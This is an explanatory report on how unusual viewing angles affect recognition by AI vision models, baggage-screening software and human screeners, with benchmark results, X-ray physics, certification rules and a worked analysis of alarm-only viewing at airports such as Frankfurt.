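- In *Object-Uni* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the compass direction in which an object faced by about 69 degrees, where random guessing gives 90. A model built for the purpose was off by about 26.
- In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), the accuracy of the tested models on a mental-rotation task with a 90-degree turn ranged from 3.5% for GLM to 40.1% for Claude.
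- Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, used strings that turn into other readable strings when upside down, as 6 turns into 9. Six of the nine open models they tested read over 90% of the strings in either position. When they saw only one version and had to predict the other, the best model was right 6.14% of the time.

*MultiView-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can combine several views of a scene, and its results give some idea of how quickly models are improving. With three views in their normal orientation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 25% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83%. When the views were rotated by 23 degrees, Opus 4.8 fell to 64%, which is a large drop for a small rotation but still three times the older model's score on the same task.

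*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest of these recent tests to recognition. The researchers asked models whether rotating one picture would produce another. With quarter and half turns, GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time on photographs, 92.25% on sketches of the same kinds of object, and 75.55% on handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse as the pictures became sparser. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on familiar, detailed content than on geometry. If so, the score on photographs is a poor guide to performance on X-ray and infrared images, which lack much of a photograph's colour and surface detail.

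The smaller open models did much worse. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.25% on the photographs, where guessing gives 50%, because it answered "no" to nearly every pair and so missed almost every match.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and the other models in these tests all had successors by December 2026, so their scores may already be out of date. None of the tests repeats the 2024 naming test on current models, so Gemini's 97.7% remains the best direct measurement of how well a large model names everyday objects in odd poses. Its successors probably do at least as well, but that is a guess, and it applies only to ordinary objects in clear pictures.

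### Generating a more familiar view

Instead of training a classifier on every angle, an engineer can try to convert an odd view into a familiar one before the classifier sees it. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, built such a method, called FoCAL. "Test-time" means that it runs while the classifier is in use and needs no retraining. For a single picture of an object, it works as follows:

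1. Software removes the background, and a generator called TRELLIS builds a 3D model of the object from the one picture. It has to guess the sides that the picture does not show.
2. A renderer draws this 3D model from 60 viewpoints, spaced 30 degrees apart.
3. Two large models score how typical each drawing looks. CLIP, the caption-matching model, gives a good score to a drawing that clearly resembles one known category. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works by removing noise from pictures, gives a good score if it can accurately predict noise that the researchers have added to the drawing. It does this best on familiar sorts of picture.
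4. The classifier labels the drawing with the best combined score.

Singhal and colleagues write the score as an "energy", which is lower for more typical pictures:

$$E(v) = \gamma_1 E_{\text{CLIP}}(v) + \gamma_2 E_{\text{diff}}(v), \qquad v^* = \arg\min_v E(v)$$

Here $v$ is a candidate view, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ weight the two models, and $v^*$ is the view that goes to the classifier.

Accuracy rose from 12.0% to 62.0% on computer-generated objects seen from their worst viewpoints, but fell somewhat on good viewpoints. The team also tested the method on frames from real videos of objects, choosing those where the classifier had given the correct label a confidence below 0.3. Accuracy on these frames rose from 5.7% to 49.5%.

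The second result is less impressive than it looks, because rotating the same frames by a random amount, without any 3D model, raised accuracy to 38.8%. The researchers had picked frames on which the classifier was doing unusually badly, so almost any change was likely to help. Always drawing TRELLIS's 3D model from the same angle gave 45.9%, so scoring the candidates added only 3.6 points. On the computer-made objects, averaging the classifier's answers over ten random generated views gave 63.7% on the worst viewpoints, slightly more than the single best-scoring view. Averaging over the ten best-scoring views gave 71.3%. Much of the benefit seems to come from having more views of the object, however the software chooses them.

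A simpler version of FoCAL, which only rotates flat pictures in steps of 45 degrees, raised a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy on randomly rotated ImageNet photographs from 49.0% to 62.4%. It lowered accuracy on upright photographs from 73.3% to 64.4%, because it sometimes turned pictures that were already the right way up. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if about 40% or more of the pictures arrive at random angles. The team suggests running it only on pictures that need it, and in an early trial a quick check distinguished upright from rotated pictures with 95% accuracy.

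FoCAL is also slow. The 3D version took 13.3 seconds to process 61 candidates for each image on a workstation graphics card, though the team had not optimised the code for speed. An attacking drone flying at 30 metres per second would cover about 400 metres in that time. For flat rotations, the team's worked example with eight candidates takes about 56 times as much computation as a single classification. Running the candidates in parallel would be faster but would need more hardware.

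Singhal and colleagues did not test X-ray or infrared images. In security work, a generator that guesses an object's hidden sides might complete a half-hidden tool as a weapon, or a weapon as a tool. A CT scanner measures the whole shape, so software could draw an item from any side without guessing.

### The smaller models in scanners and drones

A drone cannot carry the computers that run a model like Gemini. *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026) describes strict limits on power, memory and heat for on-board software, and *Generative Spatiotemporal Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that developers have turned to efficient detectors such as the YOLO family because of these limits. The Auburn team tested the third version of YOLO. Baggage software is often specialised too, and it learns from scans, which are much scarcer than the photographs used to train large models.

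Ordinary-sized networks are still sensitive to camera position. In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) tested 20 widely used classifiers trained on ImageNet, using 5,000 computer-generated images of each object. They varied nine scene features, including lighting, background and camera position. Camera distance and elevation were among the three strongest influences on the result for every network, including those with the best ImageNet scores. The networks' margin for the right label shrank especially fast when the camera viewed the object from far above or far below. This is relevant to drones, whose cameras usually look down.

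Detectors show a similar loss on aerial images. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that one standard detector's accuracy fell by 50% between ground-level and aerial images, and another's fell by 30%. The survey attributes this to high altitude and differences between cameras. People seen from high up may cover only a few pixels. The viewing angle is therefore only part of the cause, and these figures don't show how large a part.

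Developers could still use a large general model to label unusual views for training a small detector, or to check doubtful images on a server if the connection is reliable and there is time to wait. Neither step guarantees that the small detector becomes robust. EfficientNet-B7 was trained on the same 300 million pictures as a larger model in its family but remained much more vulnerable to unusual poses. In work on 3D point clouds, which record an object's surface as a set of points, *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) likewise found that robustness gained in training transfers only selectively. Buyers of scanners or drones therefore need test results at each angle for the detector installed in the device.

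## Viewing angle in baggage X-rays

The effect of viewing angle on baggage screening is better documented for people than for software. Job applicants and working screeners are worse at detecting weapons seen from unusual angles, and several suppliers report the same weakness in their software. The independent tests of recent detectors discussed here do not include separate results for each angle. Rotating an object also changes its X-ray image differently from the way it changes a photograph.

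### How an X-ray image forms

A photograph records light reflected from surfaces, so a near object hides whatever is behind it. An X-ray scanner sends radiation through the bag and measures how much comes out on the other side. Almost all commercial machines work this way, according to *A New Generation of X-ray Baggage Scanners*, and the result is a kind of shadow picture. If a ray enters the bag with strength $I_0$ and passes through thicknesses $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ of different materials, the strength that reaches the sensor is

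$$I = I_0\, e^{-(\mu_1 d_1 + \mu_2 d_2 + \cdots)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the attenuation coefficient, which measures how strongly a material weakens the beam. Metals have a high $\mu$ and clothing has a low one.

A coin can appear in a baggage X-ray as a mid-grey disc or a thin black bar, depending on its angle to the beam. If a coin 24 millimetres across and 2 millimetres thick faces the beam, its shadow is a disc. If the coin is edge-on, its shadow is a bar 24 millimetres long and 2 wide, with about a ninth of the disc's area. The bar is also darker, because the X-rays pass through more metal. If 2 millimetres of the metal stop half the X-rays, the face-on coin lets half of them through, but a ray crossing the middle of the edge-on coin meets 12 times as much metal, and only one part in 4,096 gets through.

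The coin's outline narrows faster as the coin turns towards edge-on. At an angle $\theta$ from face-on, the shadow's narrower dimension is $24\cos\theta + 2\sin\theta$ millimetres. It shrinks from 24 to about 22 millimetres over the first 30 degrees of turn, and from about 14 to 2 over the last 30. A tester who scanned the coin only at widely spaced angles could therefore miss the range in which its appearance changes fastest.

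The formula also shows why overlap, which researchers call superposition, is a problem. The sensor measures only the total in the exponent, so one pixel cannot show whether the ray crossed a single thick object or several thin ones. In a photograph, a book in front of a cup hides part of the cup, but in an X-ray image both remain visible, with their outlines crossing and their shades combined. *DERA* (2026), a paper on detecting prohibited items, lists superposition and background clutter among the defining features of real screening images.

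Screeners usually see these images in artificial colours. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that the scanner estimates the atomic number of the material at each point and sorts it into one of three categories, each with its own colour. Denser regions look darker, and regions that block all X-rays are black. The images therefore lack the printed labels, surface patterns and natural colours that help people and networks recognise things in photographs. They also give few clues about where to look, because passengers can pack almost anything next to anything else.

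### Human screeners and unusual views

Adrian Schwaninger, a psychologist then at the University of Zurich, designed a test to measure how well people cope with these difficulties. It has 256 black-and-white X-ray images of bags, half of them containing a gun or a knife. Schwaninger chose these weapons because even novices know their shapes. Each weapon appears in an easy and a difficult view, with low and high superposition, and in simple and complex bags. Participants see each image for four seconds and decide whether the bag is harmless.

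Schwaninger (2005) reported in *Increasing Efficiency in Airport Security Screening* that 284 applicants for screening jobs did substantially worse when the weapon was rotated. Superposition and complex bags also lowered their scores. Working screeners at several European airports usually did better than novices, but all three factors still affected them. People differed widely in how well they coped. Their scores had a correlation above 0.5 with their detection performance on the job, so the test measures a skill that matters at real checkpoints.

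Schwaninger's explanation resembles the earlier account of training data for neural networks. People recognise an object by matching it to views in memory, so they struggle to match a view unlike any they have seen. The remedy was a training program with 500 prohibited items, each in 72 views. Six of the views are basic ones, made by turning the item by 45 or 85 degrees, and the rest are mirrored or tilted copies. The program identifies the views each trainee finds difficult and shows them more often.

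Schwaninger judged that six basic views are enough to capture the important differences for most objects. That may be true for people, but it would be risky to assume it for software, because turning an object slightly was sometimes enough to make the classifier in the Auburn experiment misidentify it.

Many scanners run threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a picture of a fictional weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. A later study by Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues, *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance*, analysed 16,329 of these records from about 700 screeners working at a large European airport in the first half of 2007. Of the five factors compared, "view difficulty" had the largest effect on detection. Its effect size was 0.12, against 0.07 for superposition and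 0.03 for opacity, a measure of how much of the bag is too dense to see through. Clutter and bag size had no statistically significant effect. An effect size of 0.1 is conventionally considered small.

This result is weaker evidence about rotation than it appears. The researchers calculated view difficulty as the average miss rate for each item in each view, not in degrees of rotation, so an item that screeners find hard from every side also counts as having a difficult view. Using past misses to predict misses is also partly circular. Schwaninger and colleagues attribute only part of the effect to unusual viewpoints, and name the type of item and the screeners' training as other contributors.

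Their second experiment separates these influences better. They gave 200 screeners at five European sites 2,048 images, made from 1,024 bags shown once with a fictional threat and once without. They measured performance with a statistic called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. $d'$ distinguishes screeners who see better from those who just flag more bags. For example, a screener with 80% hits and 10% false alarms has a $d'$ of about 2.1. A more suspicious colleague with 90% hits and 20% false alarms has the same $d'$, because the extra hits came from a lower threshold for flagging bags.

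The combined measure of item and view again correlated most strongly with performance (0.70). But when the researchers analysed view separately from item type, superposition had the largest effect, followed by item type, bag complexity and then view. So an unusual angle makes threats harder for screeners to detect, but it was not the main difficulty in this test. Hours of computer-based training also correlated strongly with performance (0.63), and training helped especially with difficult views.

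### What suppliers report about their software

CASRA contacted 16 companies for its 2023 survey and reported on ten, though it had to reuse answers from its previous survey for two of them. Asked what makes detection harder, five of the ten suppliers named orientation or angle in the published table. SeeTrue answered "none", another supplier was still investigating, and three have no public answer. TSA has since demonstrated SeeTrue's software for alarm-only viewing in Nashville.

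These answers are useful because suppliers have little commercial reason to invent a weakness. However, the answers do not show how large the weakness is. Suppliers that disclosed detection rates reported more than 80% for almost all categories of item, and often more than 90%, but neither these rates nor the false-alarm rates are comparable between suppliers. The public table gives numerical detection rates for only two suppliers. An average rate also depends on the mix of angles in the test, so a supplier that scanned most items in easy positions would report a higher rate for the same software.

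The effort of producing training images probably limits how many angles a supplier can cover. Most suppliers told CASRA that they need hundreds if not thousands of images for each category of item, and packing and scanning real weapons takes time. Some instead merge pictures of weapons into separately recorded pictures of harmless bags. This makes it easy to add views, but merging can leave traces in the image, and the software may learn to detect these instead of the weapons.

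Ortyl, a chief engineer at the scanner manufacturer Leidos, made a more confident claim in March 2026. In *AI-Based Algorithms Elevate Airport Security Screening*, Ortyl wrote that older systems compared images with stored templates, while modern deep learning trains networks of many layers and helps to detect threats "regardless of shape, orientation, concealment method, or configuration". The article gives no test results, and the airport association that published it added a disclaimer that the views were the contributor's own.

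The statement may be correct in a narrow sense, since software can be better than template matching at every angle and still be worse at some angles than at others. But deep learning does not by itself remove the problem, because the products in CASRA's survey already relied on it. CT scanners are a better reason for optimism, because CASRA considers orientation less of an issue in CT images. The Leidos product in the survey works on CT images, but Leidos is one of the three suppliers with no public answer to the question about what makes detection harder.

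### Independent tests, and a change of scanner

Academic researchers have tested many detectors on public collections of X-ray images. Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025), in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*, compared ten detectors on six collections. They scored them by mean average precision, a standard measure that takes account of both misses and false alarms. For each type of item, testers lower the confidence threshold step by step and record two numbers. Recall $r$ is another name for the detection rate, and precision $p$ is the share of the detector's alarms that are correct. The average precision is the area under the resulting curve,

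$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

and the mean over all types of item is the detector's score. A perfect detector scores 100%. In the figures below, a detection counts if the overlap between the detector's box and the correct one is at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together.

One collection sorts its test images by how much other objects cover the item. The ten detectors scored only 1.2 to 4.9 percentage points lower on the most covered images than on the least covered. When Cani and colleagues added a component designed to handle overlap to YOLOv8, a newer YOLO detector, the detector's score on the most covered images fell from 85.2% to 77.3%. They suggest that components developed for older detectors do not fit well into newer ones.

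In another collection, some test images contain deliberately hidden items. All ten detectors scored 11 to 20 points lower on these than on the easy images. The researchers did not group the images by the item's orientation, so neither comparison isolates the effect of angle, and the study has no figures comparable to Auburn's for yaw, pitch and roll.

The same study does measure another kind of brittleness, when software trained on one scanner runs on a different one. The images come from three machines, and they differ in colour, depth and texture, partly because of wear on the machines. Training a detector on one machine's images and testing it on another's gives six combinations. In *ALDI-ray*, Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025) used the same images to test a method for adapting a detector to a new scanner without labelling the new images. A "teacher" copy of the detector processes lightly altered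 images from the new scanner, and a "student" copy learns to give the same answers on heavily altered versions. The table shows average scores over the six combinations.

| Detector | Adapted to the new scanner? | Average score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with an older network (VGG-16) | No | 40.2% | Heidari and colleagues |
| The same network with the teacher–student method | Yes | 56.4% | Heidari and colleagues |
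| A newer network (ViTDet) with the same method | Yes | 72.5% | Heidari and colleagues |
| YOLOv8 | No | 54.7% | Cani and colleagues |
| Co-DETR | No | 65.3% | Cani and colleagues |

Adapting the older network added 16 points, so at least part of its poor score probably came from the change of scanner. The cause of the rest is unclear, because neither paper reports how the detectors do on these items when training and test images come from the same machine. The choice of network seems to matter at least as much as adaptation, since Co-DETR without adaptation did better than the older network with it, if the two papers scored detections in the same way. Co-DETR is slower, taking 187 milliseconds per image on the researchers' graphics card against 7.5 for YOLOv8, but that delay would hardly matter for a bag on a belt.

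Most suppliers told CASRA that their software needs no separate calibration after installation. CASRA infers that the software tolerates differences between machines of the same model. The academic results do not contradict this, since they concern different types of scanner, but they suggest that a good score on one type is weak evidence of performance on another. Under the certification approach CASRA describes, regulators would certify the software separately for each type.

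### Adding a second view

The scanner in *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* takes two views of each bag, nearly at right angles to each other. The researchers counted a threat as found if the software detected it in either view, because an officer would see both. They added up the false alarms from the two views.

Flagging a bag when the software detects a threat in either of two views reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose the software misses 20% of threats in each view and wrongly flags 5% of harmless bags in each. If errors in the two views were independent, it would miss only 4% of threats (0.2 × 0.2) but flag nearly 10% of harmless bags. In practice, the errors are correlated. This may help the screener when misses are caused by angle, since an item at an awkward angle in one view is often at an easier one in the other. It hurts when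 misses have other causes. For example, the software will probably miss an item in both views if its training data included nothing of that kind.

*Dual-view X-ray Detection* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the benefit of adding a side view, using 146,997 pairs of images from real transport hubs. Each pair has a vertical main view and a side view. Most of the 12 categories are everyday things such as phones, laptops and drinks. One detector searches the main view. Another finds objects in the side view, and the program uses their position along the belt to locate the same objects in the main view. It then runs specialised models on those parts of the image. The largest gain was for umbrellas, whose score rose from 33.9% to 58.6%.

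That figure overstates what a second view typically adds. It is the best result for any category, and umbrellas were rare, with only 683 of the 265,331 examples in the training data. Some of the gain may also have come from the specialised models rather than the extra view. More demanding tests of two-view software are recent. *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for reasoning across both views and a model that treats the second image somewhat like a written description of the first. The model did significantly better than earlier methods across the benchmark's tasks.

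People do not always gain much from additional views. *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* compared single images with a system that showed several views as a moving picture. The system improved screeners' detection only slightly.

### What CT solves and what it gives up

A CT scanner uses its many measurements to calculate how strongly each small cube of the bag's contents weakens the beam, which allows it to separate overlapping objects. As a simplified example, suppose a ray passes through two cubes and the total attenuation is 5. The cubes could be 1 and 4, or 2 and 3. If another ray, from a different direction, crosses only the first cube and gives 2, the second cube must be 3. The scanner's computer solves the same kind of problem for a very large number of cubes.

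In the resulting three-dimensional image, the coin is a disc 24 millimetres across and 2 thick, whichever way it lay in the tray. This removes most of the dependence on a single view, but the software still has to recognise the disc when it is tilted, and a network trained only on upright shapes could still fail on turned ones. This should be easier to fix with complete 3D scans, because a developer can rotate them digitally to any angle and train on the results without packing and scanning the item again. The software also has to make use of the third dimension. One supplier told CASRA that its product was best suited to flat images because it did not benefit from 3D scans.

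The main drawback of CT is its lower resolution. CASRA notes that software for CT has to work with less fine detail than software for flat X-ray images. The manufacturer Smiths Detection combines CT for checked baggage with a scanner that takes two flat views, and describes the flat images as having even higher resolution. CT imaging is also slower, and the equipment is much more expensive. Cani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the vast majority of X-ray screening equipment in use still produced flat images.

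Hättenschwiler, Mendes and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detecting Bombs in X-Ray Images of Hold Baggage*, found that screeners accustomed to flat images performed comparably with 3D images without extensive retraining. They also concluded that quality standards written for flat images need revision before being applied to 3D ones. It is hard to tell whether the third dimension itself helps screeners, because the poorer quality of the 3D images could have hidden a benefit.

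Latscha, Merks and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting bombs in hold baggage*, removed this difference by making both kinds of image the same quality. They randomly assigned 51 professional screeners of checked baggage to one of two simulators. One showed each bag from two fixed angles, while the other let screeners rotate the bag and view thin slices of it without the clutter in front and behind. According to the summary in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35*, each screener judged 256 bags, half of which contained a bomb.

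Screeners with 3D images found more of the bombs. Their $d'$ was also higher, and their false-alarm rate did not differ significantly from the other group's, so they were not just flagging more bags. The advantage was especially valuable for complex bags. Practice might increase it, since these screeners had long experience with flat images but had never used 3D ones at work. They took longer on average, but the difference was statistically significant only for complex bags without a bomb. *Time on Task Effects during Interactive Visual Search* reports a similar trade-off among 695 participants, who were more accurate but slower when they could rotate simulated bags and zoom in than when they saw two fixed views.

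The experiment by Latscha and colleagues is good evidence for 3D images in general, but it does not measure how much of the benefit came from solving the angle problem. The researchers varied the complexity of the bags, not the orientation of the bombs, and slicing also helps by reducing overlap. The task was to judge checked bags that explosives-detection software had already flagged, whereas cabin-baggage screeners mostly look at unflagged bags and search for weapons by shape. The experiment also kept image quality equal, a condition that an actual CT scanner may not meet.

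Under alarm-only viewing, no screener rotates or slices the images of bags that the software clears, so any benefit of CT for those bags depends on how well the software uses the 3D data.

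## Frankfurt Airport's detection software and the role left to screeners

In January 2026 Frankfurt Airport began regular use of an APIDS on more than 50 CT scanners across all its terminals. Fraport, which runs the airport, announced this on 22 January, according to Passenger Terminal Today. Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* calls the deployment a first in Europe. That may be true only of its scale, because two weeks earlier SeeTrue (2026) had said that some unnamed airports were already using its software for alarm-only viewing.

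Fraport has organised and run the roughly 160 security lanes since 2023, according to Fraport's *Frankfurt is the World's First Airport to Regularly Use Walk-Through Scanners*. The German Federal Police supervise the checks, approve new equipment and certify the screeners. If each CT scanner serves one lane, the software covers about a third of the lanes.

The Federal Ministry of the Interior wrote the certification requirements for the new software, and Fraport and the police tested the system for several months in live operation. The software is very probably Smiths Detection's iCMORE, since Smiths also made the scanners. Dharma (2025), in *German FPTC approves iCMORE APIDS for use at airport security checkpoints*, reported that the police's technology centre had approved iCMORE for one Smiths scanner, the HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX, after testing it against a European standard and some additional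 German requirements.

Fraport says the software detects items that passengers may not carry in hand luggage, but its announcement does not list them. Under EU rules, an airport may use an APIDS on cabin baggage only together with equipment that detects explosives.

### Who looks at the images

Staff make the final decision about any banned item the software detects, but Fraport does not say whether anyone looks at the image of a bag in which the software detects nothing. The company says the system helps staff evaluate X-ray images, which would be true whether they saw all the images or only the flagged ones.

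Suppliers' statements do not establish whether Frankfurt's screeners view every image or only those the software flags, either. *Smiths receives civil aviation approval for AI baggage screening* (SecurityWorldMarket, April 2026) described iCMORE as offering "true alarm-only viewing", but a product with that option can also be used where screeners view every image.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires a screener to view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine. For explosives detection systems, which include CT scanners for cabin baggage, it requires either a screener to view each image or APIDS software to analyse it. Airports that use APIDS with these systems may therefore have screeners view only the images that trigger an alarm.

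The regulation generally requires staff to screen a bag again by another method after an explosives alarm. But an APIDS alarm must be resolved "to the satisfaction of the screener", which appears to let the screener clear a flagged bag after looking at the image.

At Frankfurt, therefore, people decide what to do about the software's alarms, but they may not check every bag. Whether they do makes a large difference to how many weapons get through.

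### European and American certification

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of European states, coordinates the laboratory tests. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* explains that test centres in the participating countries use common methods to check whether a product meets a performance standard. A product that passes is automatically eligible for the "EU Stamp", which the regulation generally requires before an airport can install new security equipment or APIDS software.

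Each country's aviation security authority decides whether to approve a product. Suppliers call a pass in ECAC's tests "ECAC certification", but ECAC says that its evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification. Germany approved Smiths' iCMORE more than five months before it passed those tests. When Frankfurt announced its deployment, ECAC (2026) listed only one APIDS supplier, SeeTrue, whose software had passed on 7 January. ECAC added iCMORE on 10 April.

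Both products meet APIDS Standard 1. There are three standards under the regulation, but a separate decision, C(2015) 8005, contains their requirements. The regulation alone therefore doesn't show how the standards differ or how many knives the software must find to meet any of them.

In the United States, SeeTrue (2026) announced in July that its software was the first AI product certified by the TSA for use with the Analogic ConneCT, a CT scanner. The company had already installed the software at Indianapolis airport in lanes for TSA PreCheck, a programme for travellers the agency has vetted in advance, and then in similar lanes at other airports before the football World Cup in June. These claims come from the supplier, and the TSA may have certified other AI products earlier for use with other scanners.

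The announcement says that the software shows its results on the operator's screen, but it does not say that TSA allows screeners to skip unflagged images. TSA was evaluating that practice separately in a Nashville trial, which SeeTrue called a "field operational assessment". The trial followed a demonstration at Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas and laboratory tests under a 2023 research agreement. The public cannot tell how much viewing screeners still do just from knowing that the software is certified to detect banned items.

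### What the public can learn about the tests

As of 28 July 2026, ECAC (2026) listed two APIDS products. For each, it gives the scanner models, the software version, the date of the result and the part numbers of the baggage trays. The result applies only to the listed configuration, so an airport can use these details to check whether it is running the version that passed.

The list does not include detection or false-alarm rates, the categories of item that the laboratories tested, how many examples they used or the angles at which they placed them. A pass shows that the software met a threshold, but the public does not know what the threshold was or whether the software had to meet it at every angle.

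The regulation requires that the detection of explosives be independent of the "shape, position or orientation" of the material. Its general requirement for an APIDS has no such phrase and is only that the software be able to detect banned items and raise an alarm. The detailed standards may still require tests at many angles, but the public text does not establish that the laboratories tested orientation thoroughly.

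The Smiths entry includes two software versions, and a note records a configuration change that ECAC's managers accepted as not affecting detection. The list does not show how they reached that conclusion. If a supplier retrains a network in a software update, the network may get better at most angles and worse at a few, and an average score might not reveal the loss.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a smuggler could learn how to pack a certain knife from a table showing the angles at which the software often misses it. There is less reason to withhold general information, such as whether a laboratory tests each item at ten angles or a hundred.

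### An example with 100,000 bags

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters which images a person sees. Suppose 100,000 bags pass through a checkpoint and 10 contain a banned item. The software detects 90% of the banned items and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless bags. A screener detects 80% of the banned items in the images they look at. Assume for now that the software and the screener make errors independently, and that a search by hand always finds the item.

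The software flags about 5,000 harmless bags and, on average, 9 of the 10 bags with banned items. About one in 560 flagged bags contains a banned item.

If the screener looks at every image, and an alarm from either the software or the screener leads to a search, an item gets through only when both miss it:

$$10 \times (1 - 0.9) \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.2$$

If the screener sees only flagged bags and decides which of them to search, an item is found only when both detect it:

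$$10 \times (1 - 0.9 \times 0.8) = 2.8$$

A screener working without software would miss 2 banned items, so in this example alarm-only viewing lets more through.

The difference between 0.2 and 2.8 has two sources. In 1.8 cases on average, the software flags the item but the screener looks at the image and clears the bag. In another 0.8 cases, the software misses an item that the screener would have found if shown the image. More than two thirds of the difference comes from letting the screener overrule a correct alarm. An airport that shows its screeners every image but lets them overrule the software would still miss 2 items, unless the software's alarms help the screeners recognise the items.

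Extra safety also takes time. To estimate how much, suppose that the screener wrongly picks out 3% of harmless bags, that looking at an image takes 10 seconds and that a search takes 3 minutes. The table gives rounded results.

| Arrangement | Images viewed | Harmless bags searched | Banned items missed | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener without software | 100,000 | 3,000 | 2.0 | 430 hours |
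| Screener views every image, and either alarm leads to a search | 100,000 | 7,850 | 0.2 | 670 hours |
| Screener views flagged images only and decides which bags to search | 5,000 | 150 | 2.8 | 20 hours |
| Staff search every flagged bag without viewing images | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 250 hours |

The third arrangement is the cheapest by far, which explains much of its appeal. The fourth misses fewer items and takes less staff time than an unaided screener, but it sends over 50% more passengers to a search. Its advantage depends heavily on the software. If the software detected only 75% of the banned items, this arrangement would miss 2.5 of them.

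The figure of 0.2 missed items is too low because it assumes that the screener's errors are independent of the software's, and awkward angles are hard for both. In the worst case, the screener would find nothing that the software had missed, and the second arrangement would miss 1 item instead of 0.2.

The example also assumes that staff keep every bag they want to search. Connor (2026), in *Germany*, describes how this failed at Cologne/Bonn Airport in February 2026. According to the broadcaster WDR, staff had identified suspicious items in a bag, which the monitors clearly marked as potentially dangerous. But the conveyor, part of a system installed the day before, carried the bag back to its owner, who walked into the secure area. The airport stopped departures for about two and a half hours. Better image recognition would not have prevented this, since the items had already been recognised.

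### How an automated aid can change a screener's behaviour

The example so far assumes that the screener detects 80% of banned items whatever the software does, but real screeners may respond to it. After hundreds of false alarms, they may dismiss alarms too quickly, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. They may also search less carefully when the software raises no alarm, because they assume it would have found anything dangerous.

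CASRA's researchers have studied these questions with working screeners. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) examined how the reliability of automated explosives detection affects screeners' performance and their willingness to act on its alarms (compliance). Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of false alarms and of miscues, in which the aid directs attention to the wrong place. The 2020 study is only indirect evidence about an APIDS because it concerned explosives. Screeners can often see that a marked object is not a knife, but they have more difficulty seeing that a marked block is not explosive.

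The example can show how much each kind of behaviour would matter, using numbers that are again invented and do not come from these studies. Let $p$ be the share of banned items that the software flags, $a$ the share of those that the screener then acts on, and $u$ the share that the screener finds among items the software has missed. If the screener views every image and can overrule the software, the share of items missed is

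$$p(1-a) + (1-p)(1-u)$$

With the original figures, $p$ is 0.9 and both $a$ and $u$ are 0.8, so the screener misses 20% of the items.

Suppose that false alarms make the screener dismiss more real alarms, so that $a$ falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Missed items rise from 2 to 3.8 if the screener views every image, and from 2.8 to 4.6 under alarm-only viewing. If staff must search every flagged bag, the cry-wolf effect cannot cause a miss in this way, because nobody can dismiss the alarm. Staff might still search carelessly after finding nothing in the previous 500 bags.

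Suppose instead that the screener trusts the software when it raises no alarm, so that $u$ falls from 0.8 to 0.4. This adds only 0.4 missed items, because the software has left just one item for the screener to find. If the software detected only half of the banned items, the same loss of attention would add 2 missed items.

Alarm-only viewing sets $u$ to zero, since nobody looks at unflagged bags. Its supporters can reasonably argue that removing the unflagged images loses little if screeners barely look at them when they are shown. To check this, an airport would have to measure how many threats its screeners find in bags that the software has cleared. Threat image projection could provide that figure if some of the fictional weapons appeared without an alarm.

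An alarm can also improve the screener's judgement, because a box around an object shows where to look. If this raised $a$ from 0.8 to 0.95, alarm-only viewing would miss 1.45 items, fewer than the 2 missed by an unaided screener. The break-even point is

$$a = \frac{0.8}{0.9} \approx 0.89$$

So alarm-only viewing would match a screener working alone only if the screener acted on at least 89% of correct alarms. Viewing every image with the same boxes would be safer still, at 0.65 missed items, if the screener stayed as attentive to unflagged images as before.

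### The case for alarm-only viewing

Supporters of alarm-only viewing argue that the comparison with an alert screener is unfair, because screeners may tire after looking at harmless bags for a long time and may stop expecting weapons if they almost never see one. In the example, one image in 10,000 contains a banned item, compared with about one in 560 flagged images. A screener who sees only flagged images would therefore encounter banned items about 18 times as often per image viewed.

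The example shows how large this benefit would need to be. If fatigue and rarity reduced an unaided screener's detection rate from 80% to 70%, that screener would miss 3 items out of 10. Alarm-only viewing would miss 2.8 if the screener still detected 80% of the items in flagged images, making it slightly safer than working without software. But the fairer comparison is with a screener who has the same software and sees every image. If that screener detected 80% of banned items in both flagged and unflagged images, alarm-only viewing would have to raise the detection rate on flagged images by about 9 percentage points to be safer.

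Smiths Detection argues that automating routine image review lets officers concentrate on the bags that need attention. This would probably help if an airport gave them more time for each flagged image. But Lufthansa Group (2023) argued that automatic detection could make up for a staff shortage, because fewer employees could check more passengers. If an airport uses the time saved to employ fewer screeners, it cannot also use that time to have them look more carefully.

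Lufthansa has also lobbied for common European rules on automatic detection and for progress with certification, according to *Rechtliche Grundlage zur Modernisierung der Luftsicherheitskontrollen schaffen* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister.

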